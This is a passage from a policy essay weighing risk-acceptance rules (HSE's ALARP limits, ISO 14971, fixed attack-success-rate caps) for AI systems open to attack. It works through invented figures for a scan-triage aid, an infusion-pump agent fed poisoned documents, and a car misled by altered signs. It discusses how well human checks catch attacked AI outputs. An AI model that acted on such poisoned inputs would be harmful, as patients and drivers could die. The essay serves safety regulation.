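Even if the average rates were equal, a thousand copies of one model would be more dangerous than a thousand doctors, because a letter that fools one copy will probably fool many, while the next doctor may not be fooled and doctors can warn one another. HSE's guidelines give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. For a major industrial site, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. With exactly 50 deaths,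 that averages one death every 100 years, compared with one death a year if 10,000 neighbours each faced the individual limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE designed the 50-death criterion for industrial sites and cautions against applying it to very different risks, but the concern about many deaths at once applies equally to copies of a model.

The rarity of attacks is a stronger reason to accept the risk when an attacker must visit the ward than when anyone can attack by sending a letter. Attacks may also become more common after deployment, because a system that controls thousands of pumps is a more attractive target than a prototype. When uncertainty is serious, HSE gives more weight to the possible consequences than to the estimated likelihood.

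The company that benefits from a deployment often judges its risk. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with US aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI developer may choose the criterion, baseline and test, and also select and pay the outside assessor. Developers know their systems best, and many regulators could not run these tests themselves. That is a reason to let developers do much of the measuring, but it does not give them a better claim to decide how much risk other people should accept.

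### One rate in three deployments

To see how much the rules differ, suppose capable testers measure a 10 percent attack success rate in three systems. The other figures are invented.

| | Scan-triage aid | Infusion-pump agent | Sign reading in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a successful attack | An urgent scan goes to the back of the queue | The agent sets a dangerous drip rate | The car acts on a false speed limit |
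| Attempts a year | 10 altered scans | 20 poisoned documents | 10,000 drives past altered signs |
| Successes a year | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Check | A radiologist reads every scan the same day | The pump's dose limits block half | Drivers correct 19 in 20 |
| Dangerous events left | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Chance that each one kills | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| **Deaths a year from attacks** | **0.01** | **0.1** | **1** |
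| People exposed | 50,000 patients | 4,000 patients | 100,000 drivers |
| **Risk per person per year** | **1 in 5 million** | **1 in 40,000** | **1 in 100,000** |

Leaving attacks aside, each system also prevents deaths. The triage aid saves two lives a year by finding urgent cases sooner. The pump agent reduces deaths from wrongly set pumps from 0.3 to 0.1 a year. The sign reader prevents only one death every two years, because drivers can usually read the signs themselves.

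The triage aid is the easy case because its risk is in HSE's broadly acceptable range and it saves 200 people for every one killed by an attack on it.

The pump agent is in the tolerable range, so the hospital must consider further precautions. Suppose that having a nurse confirm every change would cost £500,000 a year and prevent nine in ten of the deaths from attacks, or 0.09 deaths a year. If the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £180,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the precaution. Under ALARP, the hospital might well have to introduce it, because the cost is only about 2.8 times the benefit.

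The result depends on how well the nurses check. If they caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous changes, like Anthropic's testers, the benefit would fall to about £27,000 a year and the check would cost 18 times that. The hospital could then argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate, but it would still have to consider other precautions, such as removing the agent's control of the pump.

The sign reader poses a lower average risk per person than the pump agent, but it kills more people, and its risk is concentrated on those who drive past altered signs. Each drive past one carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death (10 percent × 5 percent × 2 percent). A commuter who passes one on ten days faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times HSE's yearly limit for the public. Suppose the carmaker could prevent nine in ten of these deaths by checking signs against a digital map, at a cost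 of £200,000 a year. The benefit would be £1.8 million, so even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the precaution.

The next table compares the verdicts before anyone adds these precautions, assuming the previous version of each system had an ASR of 20 percent. ISO 14971 does not cover cars, so the last column uses only the standard's weighing of benefit and risk.

| Rule | Scan-triage aid | Infusion-pump agent | Sign reading in a car |
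|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP and HSE's limits | Acceptable | Probably not without a nurse's check | Not without the map check |
| Benefit against risk, as in ISO 14971 | Acceptable | Not while a practicable control is missing | Not acceptable |
| No worse than the existing system | Acceptable | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Marginal risk against the previous version | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
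| A single ASR limit of 1 percent | Not acceptable | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| A single ASR limit of 15 percent | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Marginal risk and the single limits each give all three systems the same verdict because they don't account for what a successful attack does. Under the 1 percent limit, the triage aid would stay out of use and about two more people would die each year. The 15 percent limit would allow a sign reader that kills twice as many people as it saves. With the map check, that sign reader would cause 0.1 deaths a year and prevent 0.5, so using it would be safer than having no sign reader, even though one attack in ten would still succeed against its camera software.

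The number of attempts is the least certain figure in the example, but it matters much more for some systems than for others. The pump agent would become worse than setting pumps by hand if the hospital received more than 40 poisoned documents a year, rather than the assumed 20. The triage aid would prevent more deaths than it caused unless attackers altered at least 2,000 scans a year, rather than the assumed 10. A regulator who distrusted every estimate of future attacks could still reasonably approve the triage aid.
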